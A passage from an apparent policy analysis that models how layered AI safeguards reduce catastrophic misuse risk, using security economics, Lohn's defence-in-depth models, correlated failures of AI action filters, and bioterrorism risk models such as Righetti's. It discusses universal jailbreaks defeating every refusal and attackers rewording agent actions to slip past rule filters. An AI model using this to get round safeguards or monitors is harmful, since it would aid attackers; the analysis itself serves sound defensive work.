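A government could try to change these incentives through liability law. *Strict liability* makes a party pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, while a *negligence* rule makes it pay only if it took less care than a set standard.

In Varian's total-effort case, strict liability works. The law makes the party with the lowest cost of effort pay for the other's losses, so that party does all the work. The other does nothing, because full compensation leaves it no worse off if the system fails. This is harmless because having one party do everything was already the cheapest way to protect the system. But under the weakest-link rule, protection depends on whoever makes the least effort, so compensating a party for failure can remove the protection that liability was supposed to encourage.

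A standard of due care avoids this. A party that meets the standard owes nothing, so the others cannot count on it for compensation if they reduce their effort. A party that falls short bears everyone else's losses as well as its own, so it gains by raising its effort until it complies. In the example of the three developers, the level of effort that maximises total benefit minus total cost gives a reliability of 77 percent. This is below 90 percent because the third developer's effort is so expensive. If the law requires that level, each developer gains by complying when it expects the others to comply.

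This result holds only if the party at fault can pay. A company that contributed to a pandemic would probably go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims. A standard of care for catastrophic misuse would therefore need inspections and penalties that apply before any attack.

### A defender with many fronts

So far we have treated the danger as constant, but real attackers respond to what defenders do. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) analyses a contest in which the defender must hold every front and the attacker needs to win only one. Both sides decide how much to spend on each front, and the defender's chance of holding a front equals its share of the total spending there.

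Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018) give the full solution in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* and prove that it is unique. Suppose there are n fronts, and success is worth D to the defender and A to the attacker. If D is at least (n − 1) times A, both sides spread their spending evenly across the fronts, and the defender spends D/A times as much as the attacker. The defender therefore holds any one front with probability D/(A + D), and all n fronts with probability [D/(A + D)]ⁿ.

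If D is 200 and A is 40, a defender with one front holds it 83 percent of the time. With four fronts, the defender holds them all 48 percent of the time, and with six, 33 percent. With more than six, the defender sometimes surrenders by spending nothing on any front. With eleven, the defender surrenders half the time and has an overall chance of about 18 percent of holding every front. Clark and Konrad conclude that a defender with many fronts can expect no net benefit from the contest, even with an advantage on each front.

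This setting is the most favourable to the view that partial defence is futile, but even here giving up makes sense only when there are many fronts and the attacker's stake is not much smaller than the defender's. Measured by what each side could spend, society's stake in preventing a pandemic is vastly larger than a lone attacker's. Partial measures also help when those conditions are not met. Closing two of the four fronts lowers the attacker's chance of success from 52 percent to 31 percent.

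Kovenock and colleagues tested the predictions on 96 Purdue University students in a game with four targets. In theory, when a side's chance of winning a target equals its share of the spending there, the attacker should attack all four. More than half the time, the students attacked at most one target, and less than a quarter of the time they attacked all four. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people naturally concentrate on one target when one success is enough. Students playing for small sums are weak evidence about terrorists, but the result is a reason not to count on attackers to divide their effort among many targets.

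Varian also sketches a contest between a defender and an attacker, in which the chance of failure depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If effort is less of a burden to the defender than to the attacker, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter further attacks. If it is less of a burden to the attacker, the attacks continue and the defender has to make as much effort as possible. A modest improvement in defence can end the attacks if it is enough to move from the second case to the first. However, an attacker who would do almost anything to succeed will not give up in this model.

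### Why most internet users go unharmed

The weakest link does not by itself determine how often internet users are harmed. Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, cite a survey in which 90 percent of users shared passwords between accounts and 20 percent had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates put the share of users who have an account hijacked each year below 5 percent.

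Their explanation is that criminals on the internet mostly attack crowds. An attacker who sends the same attack to a huge number of people cannot choose each person's weakest point, and must make a profit on the whole campaign. The attacker's expected profit is

(1 − s) × (q1G1 + q2G2 + … + qNGN) − C

where s is the chance that a bank or other service blocks the fraud, q is the chance that a given user falls for the attack, G is the gain from that user, and C is the cost of attacking all N of them. Each user's precautions lower one term in the sum. When enough users take enough care, the whole campaign loses money and nobody runs it, so careless users escape as well. Florêncio and Herley call this a sum-of-effort defence, which is the total-effort rule under another name.

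They give the example of people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that 1 percent of users do this, and that a program can find the dog's name for 1 percent of users and the bank username for 1 percent. If these are independent, the attack opens one account in a million. If a hundred criminals try this and share the proceeds, and each account holds $100, each criminal earns an average of a millionth of a dollar per user attacked.

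In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley uses the same reasoning to argue against the belief that a defender must block every possible attack. That belief implies that "failure to do everything is equivalent to doing nothing", which would make almost any single security measure worthless. Herley points out that the internet had two billion users at the time, so even two million criminals would be outnumbered a thousand to one, and most users could not have a determined attacker of their own.

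### An attacker who wants one catastrophe

This objection to the weakest-link rule is strong for ordinary cybercrime, but the two papers make fairly clear that much of it fails for catastrophic misuse. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers who act from revenge, curiosity or a desire for fame, and those who are after one particular victim. An attacker of this last kind looks for the best ratio of success to cost, and so does exploit that victim's weakest link. Herley adds that the need for profit no longer constrains an attacker if the gain is infinite or the attack costs nothing. Someone who wants to kill millions of people, and sees one success as worth any number of failures, comes close to having an infinite gain.

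Criminals also have trouble telling profitable targets from unprofitable ones, but this protects the public less when attackers are looking for a gap in AI safeguards. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a 2010 paper by Herley, argues that attackers who put effort into each victim need high-value victims to be easy to see. In Herley's example, one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one attack in 20 to pay off, so the criminal must find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. A publicised jailbreak makes a weak AI safeguard easy to see, and an attacker choosing between a handful of leading models can try them all or read about which has the weakest safeguards. Searching is more of an obstacle when there are hundreds of suppliers and any of them might report a suspicious enquiry to the police.

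The resources an attack requires still matter without a profit motive, because even a fanatic has limited time, money and freedom. Suppose an attacker has two years, each attempt takes six months, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of success. Four attempts give a 3.9 percent chance overall. A safeguard that doubles the time needed for each attempt allows only two attempts and lowers the overall chance to about 2 percent. Limited resources constrain attacks here, as the need for profit does in Florêncio and Herley's model, but they cannot make an attack seem pointless to the attacker.

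Attackers who gain access may also still fail to cause harm. Herley notes that criminals sell stolen bank passwords for fractions of a penny on the dollar, because turning a password into money is difficult. Banks can reverse most transfers, and they run a series of checks, any one of which may catch the fraud. Florêncio and Herley describe these checks as a best-shot defence. Someone with an answer from a chatbot likewise has much left to do before they have a working weapon, and the remaining obstacles apply whether or not the attacker wants money. But if all of those obstacles fail, nobody can reverse the result the way a bank can reverse most transfers.

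A determined attacker therefore seems to face something like a weakest link when choosing a model, but has limited resources and much left to do afterwards. Many would-be attackers will be less determined or less well informed. If they use whichever model they already have, they spread the risk across developers, and each developer's safeguards reduce it, as under total effort.

### Waiting to see which link breaks

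Defenders often don't know which link is weakest. In 2009 Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore modelled this as an "iterated weakest link". In each round, attackers exploit the easiest gap, the defender learns which one it was and can close it, and the attackers move on to the next. As Florêncio and Herley report, Böhme and Moore find that spending too little on security at first can be rational, because a defender who waits avoids paying to close gaps that nobody would have exploited.

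Suppose a system has ten possible gaps, closing each costs 1, and attackers will find only two of them. Closing all ten in advance costs 10. Waiting costs 2 for repairs plus the damage from two attacks, so waiting is cheaper if each attack does less than 4 in damage. If each does 1,000 in damage, waiting costs 2,002.

Waiting for the first attack is therefore a bad policy when that attack may be a catastrophe. But a defender can often discover a gap before anyone uses it for mass harm. A developer that pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, or notices users getting past its safeguards for less harmful purposes, can repair the weakness at little cost. Developers cannot repair copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. With a closed model, the developer still has to repair each gap before a capable attacker has used it long enough to finish a weapon.

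## Attacks with many steps: when a small cut does more than its share

Few safeguards make a necessary step of an attack impossible. Most only make it harder, and then it matters how many steps they affect.

When an attack needs every step to work, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If an attack has twenty steps and each succeeds 90 percent of the time, the attack succeeds about 12 percent of the time (0.9^20). If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, the attack succeeds about 1 percent of the time. Lowering each step's chance by a ninth therefore cuts the attacker's overall chance by about nine tenths.

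| Steps lowered from 90% to 80% | Chance that the whole attack succeeds | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | – |
| 1 | 10.8% | 11% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 45% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 69% |
| All 20 | 1.2% | 91% |

A safeguard that cuts the chance of success at one step by a fraction c therefore cuts the whole attack's chance of success by the same fraction. If it makes that cut at each of k steps, only (1 − c)^k of the attack's original chance remains. Catastrophic risk falls by about the same percentage as the attack's chance of success, as long as the expected number of successes, λ, is well below one.

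If a safeguard lowers a step's chance of success by a fixed number of percentage points, it helps most at steps where attackers already struggle. Lowering a step's chance from 90 to 80 percent cuts the whole attack's chance of success by 11 percent, while lowering it from 20 to 10 percent halves the attack's chance.

Help from an AI model compounds in the same way. Raising the chance of success at each of the twenty steps from 80 to 90 percent makes the whole attack about ten times as likely to succeed, but raising a single step from 80 percent to certainty makes it only 25 percent more likely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies this reasoning to biological attacks, which Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson have also modelled as a chain of steps. A model that mainly supplies information may add little while the physical stages remain very hard. But laboratory automation and AI design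 tools are beginning to make those stages easier too. If AI comes to help with most of the steps, withholding that help will reduce the risk more.

The twenty-step calculation assumes that failing any step ends the attack. If attackers get two independent tries at each step, their chance of passing it rises from 90 to 99 percent without the safeguard and from 80 to 96 percent with it. The attack then succeeds 82 percent of the time without the safeguard and 44 percent with it, so the safeguard cuts the chance of success by 46 percent instead of 91 percent.

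### Lohn's model of layered defences

If an attacker has to get past every defence, the chances of getting past each one multiply, for the same reason as they do with steps. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks whether layered defences could hold if AI let attackers launch enormous numbers of cyberattacks. Lohn supposes that AI makes every attempt different. A computer worm, by contrast, repeats one method, so a defence that stops one copy usually stops them all.

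In the model, N attempts each face n defences, and each defence fails with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt gets past everything with probability p^n. The chance that at least one does so is

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

This is the formula for catastrophic risk, with p^n as the chance that a single attempt succeeds. When L is small, it almost equals the expected number of successes, N × p^n. A defender who will accept a risk of L can therefore withstand about

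N ≈ L/p^n

attempts. Lohn's example has ten defences that each fail 43 percent of the time. Then p^n is about 0.0002, and five attackers have a 1-in-1,000 chance of at least one breach.

Halving the number of attackers halves that risk. Making each of the ten defences fail a tenth less often cuts it by 65 percent, because the reductions multiply. Withstanding a million times as many attackers takes 17 more defences of the same quality. Lohn calls increases of this kind small, though a rise from ten to 27 seems large, and acknowledges that extra defences can slow down work and annoy users.

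Risk can stay saturated even when improvements compound across steps. If 100,000 attackers face the same ten defences, λ is about 22. Making each defence fail 10 percent less often lowers λ to 7.5, but a breach is still practically certain. Halving each defence's failure rate lowers λ to 0.02 and the risk to 2 percent.

In Lohn's second version, each defence only has to slow attackers down while the defender looks for them. Suppose a defence takes as long to overcome as the defender needs, on average, to notice someone attacking it. The attacker then gets past it unnoticed 37 percent of the time, and past n such defences with probability 0.37^n. If both sides speed up by the same factor, this probability stays the same, but attackers can fit in more attacks. If both speed up a millionfold, the defender needs 14 more defences to offset the extra attacks. If only the attackers double their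 speed, the defender needs twice as many defences just to keep the chance of success per attack the same.

### Attackers who learn from their failures

Lohn also considers attackers who keep trying one defence until they break it, after which it stays broken for them. A defence that gives way on one attempt in 20 takes an average of 19 failures, so 15 of them take 285. Each failure also gives the defender a chance to notice the attacker, remove them and repair everything. If u is the chance of escaping notice each time, Lohn puts an attacker's chance of getting through at

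u^(n(1 − p)/p)

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of being detected, an attacker's chance of getting through undetected is 0.95^285, or about 1 in 2.2 million. The chance that at least one of 100,000 attackers gets through is then under 5 percent. Doubling the number of defences, the number of attempts needed to get past each one, or the detection rate lowers that chance to about 1 in 100 million. If the number of attackers also doubles, it rises only to about 2 in 100 million.

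These figures are much too optimistic on Lohn's own assumptions. The formula assumes that every attacker fails the average number of times, but the number is random, and lucky attackers who fail far fewer times cause most of the breaches. An attempt is about as likely to break a defence as to lead to detection, so an attacker has a 51 percent chance of breaking each defence before being detected. About one attacker in 22,000 gets past 15 defences in a row, so 100,000 attackers would produce 4.5 successes on average, and the chance of at least one is 99 percent. Lohn's figure of under 5 percent is right only if every defence takes a fixed amount of work to break.

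The effect is still more than proportional after this correction. Doubling the detection rate, or the number of attempts each defence takes, lowers the risk from 99 percent to about 1 percent. Doubling the number of defences lowers it to 0.02 percent. But the defender now needs 22 defences, rather than 15, to bring the risk below 5 percent.

Lohn assumes that attackers do not share what they learn, because defenders might be listening. That is less plausible for jailbreaks, which people who mean no harm sometimes publish. On the other hand, the model leaves out that fixing a weakness after catching one attacker can also stop others who were using it.

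### When one skill or one flaw decides several steps

All of these results assume independence, meaning that getting past one defence does not make an attacker any more likely to get past the next. An obvious reason to doubt this is that attackers differ in skill. Suppose an attack has five steps and attackers pass each of them half the time on average. Multiplying the averages gives a 3 percent chance of completing the attack. But suppose half the attackers are skilled and pass each step 90 percent of the time, while the others pass 10 percent of the time. The average across all attackers is still one half at each step, but 30 percent of them complete the attack.

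This is because the first step eliminates most of the unskilled attackers. Those who reach the second step pass it 82 percent of the time, and those who reach later steps pass each one about 90 percent of the time. Multiplying the steps' success rates still gives the right answer if each rate covers only the attackers who reached that step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* defines its figures for biological attacks this way and conditions them on the type of attacker, but its model of cyberattacks leaves out the correlation between stages.

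The same problem affects Lohn's ten defences. If half the attackers beat each defence 86 percent of the time and the other half never do, the average failure rate is still 43 percent, but the chance that at least one of five attackers gets through rises from 0.1 percent to 44 percent. Lohn points out that using an average is cautious when the defences differ. If one defence always fails and another never does, their average failure rate is 50 percent, but together they stop everyone. When the attackers differ, using an average understates the risk.

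Correlation can also take away the extra benefit of a safeguard that covers many steps. A safeguard that separately makes each of five steps a tenth less likely to succeed lowers the chance that the whole attack succeeds by 41 percent, for skilled and unskilled attackers alike. But the number of successful attacks falls by only a tenth if the safeguard stops the same tenth of attackers at every step.

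Universal jailbreaks are dangerous because they let an attacker get past every refusal. Suppose an attack has five steps, a model refuses to help with each, and one attacker in ten can get past any given refusal. If the refusals were independent, one attacker in 100,000 would get help with all five steps. But if that tenth of attackers had a universal jailbreak, one in ten would get help with all five.

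*Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) allows for mild dependence between defences by multiplying p by a factor f for each defence after the first. If f is 1.5, the ten defences fail together 38 times as often, and the risk from five attackers rises from 0.1 percent to 4 percent. Each additional defence still stops 35 percent of the attackers who have beaten all the others.

A flaw that defeats every layer is worse. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling generative AI, shows that adding layers cannot guarantee a joint failure rate below the probability of a common cause that defeats them all. If a shared flaw lets one attempt in 1,000 past all ten of Lohn's defences, about 0.12 percent of attempts get through in total. Ten more defences with the same flaw lower this only to 0.10 percent. Without the flaw, the added defences would have stopped more than 99.9 percent of the attempts that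 got past the first ten.

### How often real layers fail together

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the general formula for the chance that two detectors both miss an attack. It is the product of the detectors' average miss rates plus the covariance, which measures how far the attacks that are hard for one are also hard for the other. They write that claims of independence are "rarely (if ever) correct".

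Suppose that half of all attacks are crude and half are subtle, and that two detectors each miss 2 percent of the crude ones and 38 percent of the subtle ones. Each misses 20 percent overall. If their misses were independent, 4 percent of attacks would get past both, but 7.2 percent do. If the second detector had the reverse weaknesses, only 0.8 percent would. Two layers can therefore stop more attacks than independent layers would if each is strong where the other is weak, which Littlewood and Strigini call "tailored diversity".

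Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested software engineers' long-held hope that separately written programs would fail independently. The programs were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than expected if failures were independent. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), code written by different AI models shows the same pattern. Taking a majority vote among five versions improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the versions had failed independently.

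The measurement closest to AI safeguards comes from Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. Yang tested filters that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, using 560 actions they should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 percent of these actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1 percent would have got past both, but 5.2 percent did. Pairing one of the judges with a set of fixed rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4 percent, and 1.3 percent got past both, close to the 1.4 percent expected if the misses were independent.

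When Yang counted referrals to a human as misses, two judges were worth only 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and four were worth 1.65. A judge paired with the fixed rules was worth about two. The sample was too small to establish that even a judge and the rules were independent, and nobody was adapting attacks to the filters. Yang notes that someone who had learned the rules could word an action to avoid them all.

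Yang also found that improving one layer does not always improve the whole stack. Extra rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the judges were already catching nearly all of the actions that the new rules caught, and the combined filters stopped no more actions than before. A developer who tested each safeguard separately would have counted the extra rules as an improvement.

### Steps with more than one route

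Some steps offer a choice, and the attacker needs only one route to work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives the example of getting into a computer network, either by tricking an employee or through a software flaw. If the routes succeed independently, the chance of passing the step is

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…

with one term for each route. This has the same form as the formula for catastrophic risk, with routes in place of attackers, so it saturates too. Three routes that each work 30 percent of the time give a 66 percent chance of passing the step. Closing one of them lowers that to 51 percent, a fall of 22 percent. Making all three a tenth less likely to work lowers it by only 7 percent. If each route works 90 percent of the time, closing one lowers the chance of passing from 99.9 to 99 percent, and closing two still leaves 90 percent.

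Two of the six stages in the paper's biological model, acquisition and delivery, have alternative routes. The paper warns that multiplying the stages' probabilities together understates the chance of success if only one route is counted at each of these two stages. If each had three routes with a 30 percent chance of working, the true chance of success would be almost five times the single-route result.

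That assumes an attacker can try every route. Someone with the time, money or skill for only one has a 30 percent chance at that stage, so the plain product is correct for them. The paper leaves open how easily attackers can switch routes, but suggests that this depends on the type of attacker.

Safeguards can still compound when steps have alternative routes, but less strongly. If an attack has five steps, each with three routes that have a 30 percent chance of working, making every route a tenth less likely to work lowers the chance of the whole attack by 30 percent, compared with 41 percent when each step has only one route. Closing a single route does much less. An attacker who can switch between AI models has alternative routes wherever a model would help.

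### Which layers are worth adding

Layering safeguards reduces risk disproportionately when attackers can't bypass the layers and getting past one helps little with the next. The second condition can make a weak safeguard as valuable as a strong one. Suppose a model's refusals let through 20 percent of attackers. If a classifier would stop 80 percent of attackers on its own but stops only half of those who get past the refusals, 10 percent still get through. An identity check that stops only half of all attackers would also leave 10 percent, if forging an identity and tricking a model are unrelated skills.

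Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, reach the same conclusion about methods for making AI systems behave as intended. Ten methods that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10 percent of the time if their failures always coincided. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method if it fails in different circumstances from the others.

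It is harder to say which safeguards fail in different circumstances from one another. *SAGE* recommends using different vendors, training data and types of system. Yang's results support mixing types of system, but give little support to mixing vendors. Where Yang had clear records of which models had answered, pairing judges from different companies helped about as little as pairing judges from one company. A refusal-trained model and a classifier built on a similar model may therefore fail in many of the same cases, even if different companies made them. An identity check seems more likely to add an independent layer, because it does not depend on how a model processes a request.

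## Unequal attackers: what models of bioterrorism show

An identity check that stops a thousand curious amateurs may reduce the risk less than one that stops a single trained biologist. Bioterrorism researchers have tried to estimate how skill and intent vary among possible attackers, and their models let us compare safeguards by whom they stop.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, treat a biological attack as a chain of steps and ask who would most likely be behind a successful one. They assume that attackers' power, roughly their resources and ability, follows a power law. Each doubling of power cuts the number of attackers by the same factor, so there are very many weak attackers and very few strong ones. They also assume that an attacker's chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve, which stays near zero for weak attackers, climbs steeply over a middle range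 and levels off near certainty for strong ones.

On these assumptions, the attacker would probably be powerful, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weaker attackers quickly become the more likely source.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. It has a million weak attackers, 10,000 moderate ones and 100 powerful ones, all equally likely to try. A weak attacker passes each step 5 percent of the time, a moderate one 50 percent and a powerful one 95 percent. The table gives each group's share of the expected successes.

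| Steps in the attack | Weak attackers | Moderate attackers | Powerful attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| 1 | 91% | 9% | 0.2% |

A powerful attacker is 19 times as likely as a weak one to pass one step, and about 6 trillion times as likely to pass ten. Weak attackers outnumber powerful ones by 10,000 to one, so most of the attackers who pass a single step are weak, but nearly all of those who pass ten are powerful.

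A safeguard that stops nine in ten weak attackers and nobody else stops 89 percent of all attackers. If successes are rare, it removes almost none of the risk from a ten-step attack, 44 percent from a two-step attack and 82 percent from a one-step attack. An AI model that carried out several steps for its user would in effect leave the user with a shorter attack, so safeguards that stop large numbers of weak attackers would become more valuable.

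When the steps differ in difficulty, Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest one limits attackers most. Someone with a 95 percent chance of passing each of nine steps and a 1 percent chance of passing the tenth has a 0.63 percent chance of completing the attack. Help that made the nine easy steps certain would raise this only to 1 percent, while help that raised the chance of passing the hard step to 10 percent would raise it to 6.3 percent. It therefore matters a great deal whether a model can help with the hardest step.

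### Montague's single hard step

Montague, a senior scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that by far the hardest step in designing a new organism to cause a global catastrophe is finding out whether it will spread outside the laboratory. That depends mostly on the surroundings, so nobody can calculate it from the design. Testing is slow and expensive, and the designer has to repeat it after every change. Montague estimates that this step is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than those before it, and expects AI to make little difference because the obstacle is a lack of data.

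A step like this could reverse the result for short attacks. In the table's one-step attack, weak attackers account for 91 percent of expected successes. If the attack also had a second step that weak attackers pass one time in ten million, moderate ones one time in 10,000 and powerful ones one time in ten, powerful attackers would account for 95 percent.

Montague concludes that lone attackers lack the resources for a catastrophe of this kind. States have the resources, but they mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. That leaves ideological groups that are large enough to pay for the testing and small enough to escape notice, such as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons. Montague therefore expects little from access controls such as screening DNA orders, because a group that could afford the testing could easily get round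 them, and argues that intelligence agencies should look for large, costly programmes instead.

Montague reads Sandberg and Nelson as saying that weak actors together pose most of the danger. Their abstract makes a more conditional claim, that the likely perpetrator is a powerful one until the number of steps falls. Both sides agree that an exceptionally hard step would keep weak attackers out, but neither has measured how hard the step is. Montague offers the model because empirical data are missing, and the multiple of tens of millions comes from reasoning about ecosystems, not from an experiment.

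The argument also concerns only new organisms and global catastrophes. Health authorities would already have tests, treatments and experience if the disease were known, so Montague expects less harm in that case. A disease could still kill tens of thousands of people without meeting Montague's definition of a high-consequence agent, and a lone attacker might be able to cause an outbreak of that size.

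The historical record does not settle which attackers are most dangerous. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites an estimate that Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Its attempts at biological weapons failed, and it turned to the nerve gas sarin. In a database of terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 26 percent of the 82 attempts by individuals succeeded, compared with 48 percent of the other 499. This fits the view that groups are more capable, but success means only that somebody obtained a weapon, and Righetti warns that such databases probably miss many failures. Biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people between 1970 and 2019.

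For AI safeguards, the attackers AI would help most matter more than the most dangerous ones. A government with its own weapons laboratories would lose little if a chatbot refused to answer it. Righetti studies lone attackers because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to change their chances. Righetti regards the resulting estimates as a lower bound on biological risk from all sources.

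### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, defines a lone attacker as one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic is an outbreak of a transmissible disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model multiplies six factors:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

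A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to try. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, which depends partly on how long they would persevere. O is the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles such as suppliers' checks and the police. R is the chance that such a person spends at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus as a weapon. E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the average number of deaths if it does. Multiplying A, L, O, R and E gives the expected number of epidemics a year, which is λ for this kind of attack.

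Righetti's totals make sense only if O is the share of people who get through, as one table labels it. Some of the other tables label it as the share who would be caught or stopped.

Righetti estimates the factors separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else with enough money. In the AI scenario, a future model used without safeguards raises science graduates' chance of success in the laboratory by 10 percentage points and gives competent help with planning. Arrows in the table mark values that change in that scenario.

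| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past practical obstacles (O) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Share of the risk | 70% → 18% | 23% → 63% | 8% → 19% |

The shares in the last row come from multiplying the point values above them, with the chance of an epidemic, E, set at 20 percent for every group. They are not Righetti's own figures. Biology PhDs make up less than 0.1 percent of the people in the model but account for about 70 percent of the risk without AI help. Righetti's own baseline attack rates for the groups, 0.35, 0.1 and 0.05 percent a year, give almost the same split.

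The products add up to an annual risk of 0.17 percent without AI help and 1.4 percent with it. Righetti's simulations, which draw each factor from a range, give medians of 0.15 and 1.05 percent. The two methods can give different results because the median of a simulated product need not equal the product of the point values. Some of Righetti's tables also put O at 26 percent for everyone without a doctorate. With that value, the totals are 0.16 and 1.1 percent, PhDs account for 74 percent of the baseline risk, and science graduates account for 60 percent of the risk with AI help.

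The factors rest on very different kinds of evidence. Education statistics and wealth surveys give a fair idea of how many people are in each group. For laboratory success, Righetti relies mainly on expert opinion, and the experts disagree strongly. Some think even someone with a biology PhD would struggle outside their own specialty, while others think most novices could succeed with online courses.

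Willingness to attack is even harder to estimate. Righetti compares attackers of this kind with past bioterrorists who might have chosen a transmissible disease if they could, which gives science graduates a rate of about 0.01 per million people a year. A comparison with known plots to assassinate American presidents gives about 0.1, and Righetti chooses a value between the two, 0.03. Righetti gives PhDs a higher rate, partly because they are more likely to think of such an attack and to expect it to work. Investigators suspected an anthrax researcher, Bruce Ivins, of sending the 2001 anthrax letters.

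Righetti also sets O higher than it would be for graduates in general, because people who succeed in the laboratory are probably also more likely to overcome practical obstacles.

### Who matters once AI helps

Without AI help, one biology PhD poses as much risk in this model as about 400 science graduates or 12,000 people in the remaining group. A measure that stopped all 220 million people without a PhD would remove only 30 percent of the risk. With AI help, one PhD poses as much risk as about 37 science graduates, and the same measure would remove 82 percent of the risk.

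A perfect AI safeguard would remove only the uplift from AI, cutting the risk from 1.4 to 0.17 percent, a fall of 87 percent. Withholding help only from science graduates would remove 60 percent of the risk, and withholding it only from PhDs would remove 9 percent. So a rule that let vetted biologists keep the help could still remove most of the risk.

How much a partial safeguard reduces the risk depends on which people it stops. If it withholds AI help from half the people in every group, the risk falls by 44 percent. Another safeguard might withhold help from 90 percent of people without a relevant degree, half of the science graduates and none of the PhDs. That would stop 86 percent of the people in the model, but the risk would fall by only 47 percent. A developer who reported the 86 percent figure would make the safeguard sound almost twice as effective as it was.

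Risk depends on willingness multiplied by ability. In Righetti's AI scenario, the number of people capable of an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are less inclined to try than PhDs. The sevenfold rise also assumes that better odds of success would double the share of graduates and others who try. If willingness did not change, the point values would give an annual risk of 0.8 percent instead of 1.4 percent. A safeguard that made success look unlikely might therefore lower both willingness and ability.

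Righetti shows how large this interaction could become by varying the values for science graduates. Raising only their laboratory success rate to 10 percent leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their willingness to one per million leaves expected deaths below 33,000. Raising both brings expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

Another scenario adds AI help in identifying more dangerous viruses. This raises the annual chance of an epidemic from 1.05 to 1.3 percent and expected deaths from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. A safeguard that blocked only this help would barely change the chance of an epidemic but would prevent almost three quarters of the expected deaths.

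By contrast, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* found that no single factor dominated the added risk in its models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. If AI raised each of four factors by half, the total risk would rise about fivefold, and a safeguard that cancelled the effect on one factor would remove only a third of that total. In Righetti's model, cancelling just the rise in science graduates' laboratory success would remove 58 percent. Safeguards against cyberattacks may therefore need to act on several factors to remove as much risk.

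### Why a million capable people do not saturate the risk

Hardly any of the 981,000 people able to cause an epidemic would try, so this world is less like Bostrom's saturated case than it sounds. The point values imply one attempt by a capable attacker about every 15 years with AI help and every 115 years without it. Most of those attempts would not cause an epidemic.

Sotos gave each of 180,000 researchers a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation in any year. Righetti's model includes about as many biology PhDs, but without AI help each has about a one-in-125-million chance of causing an epidemic in a given year. Sotos's probability is more than 100 times higher for people with similar training, even though Righetti counts much smaller disasters.

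When the annual risk of catastrophe is about 1 percent, it is nearly proportional to the number of attackers. Halving that number in every group would therefore remove almost exactly half of the risk over one year and 49 percent over a decade.

The result depends little on the central estimate. The upper end of Righetti's 90 percent range for the AI scenario is about 13 percent a year, and at that level halving the attackers would still remove 48 percent of the annual risk. Over a decade, saturation begins to matter, and halving the attackers would remove 34 percent of the risk. Attacks by states and larger groups would add to λ, but only a very large increase would change the result for a single year.

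### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to review the model and give their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual risk was 0.1 percent without AI help and 0.6 percent with it. These are close to Righetti's figures, but the reviewers had read a draft of the reasoning, which probably moved their estimates closer to those figures. Some reviewers' 90 percent ranges did not overlap.

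Righetti also used a larger survey as evidence. Its participants made their forecasts before they could see any of Righetti's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

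The median expert put that chance at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected a model to do this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

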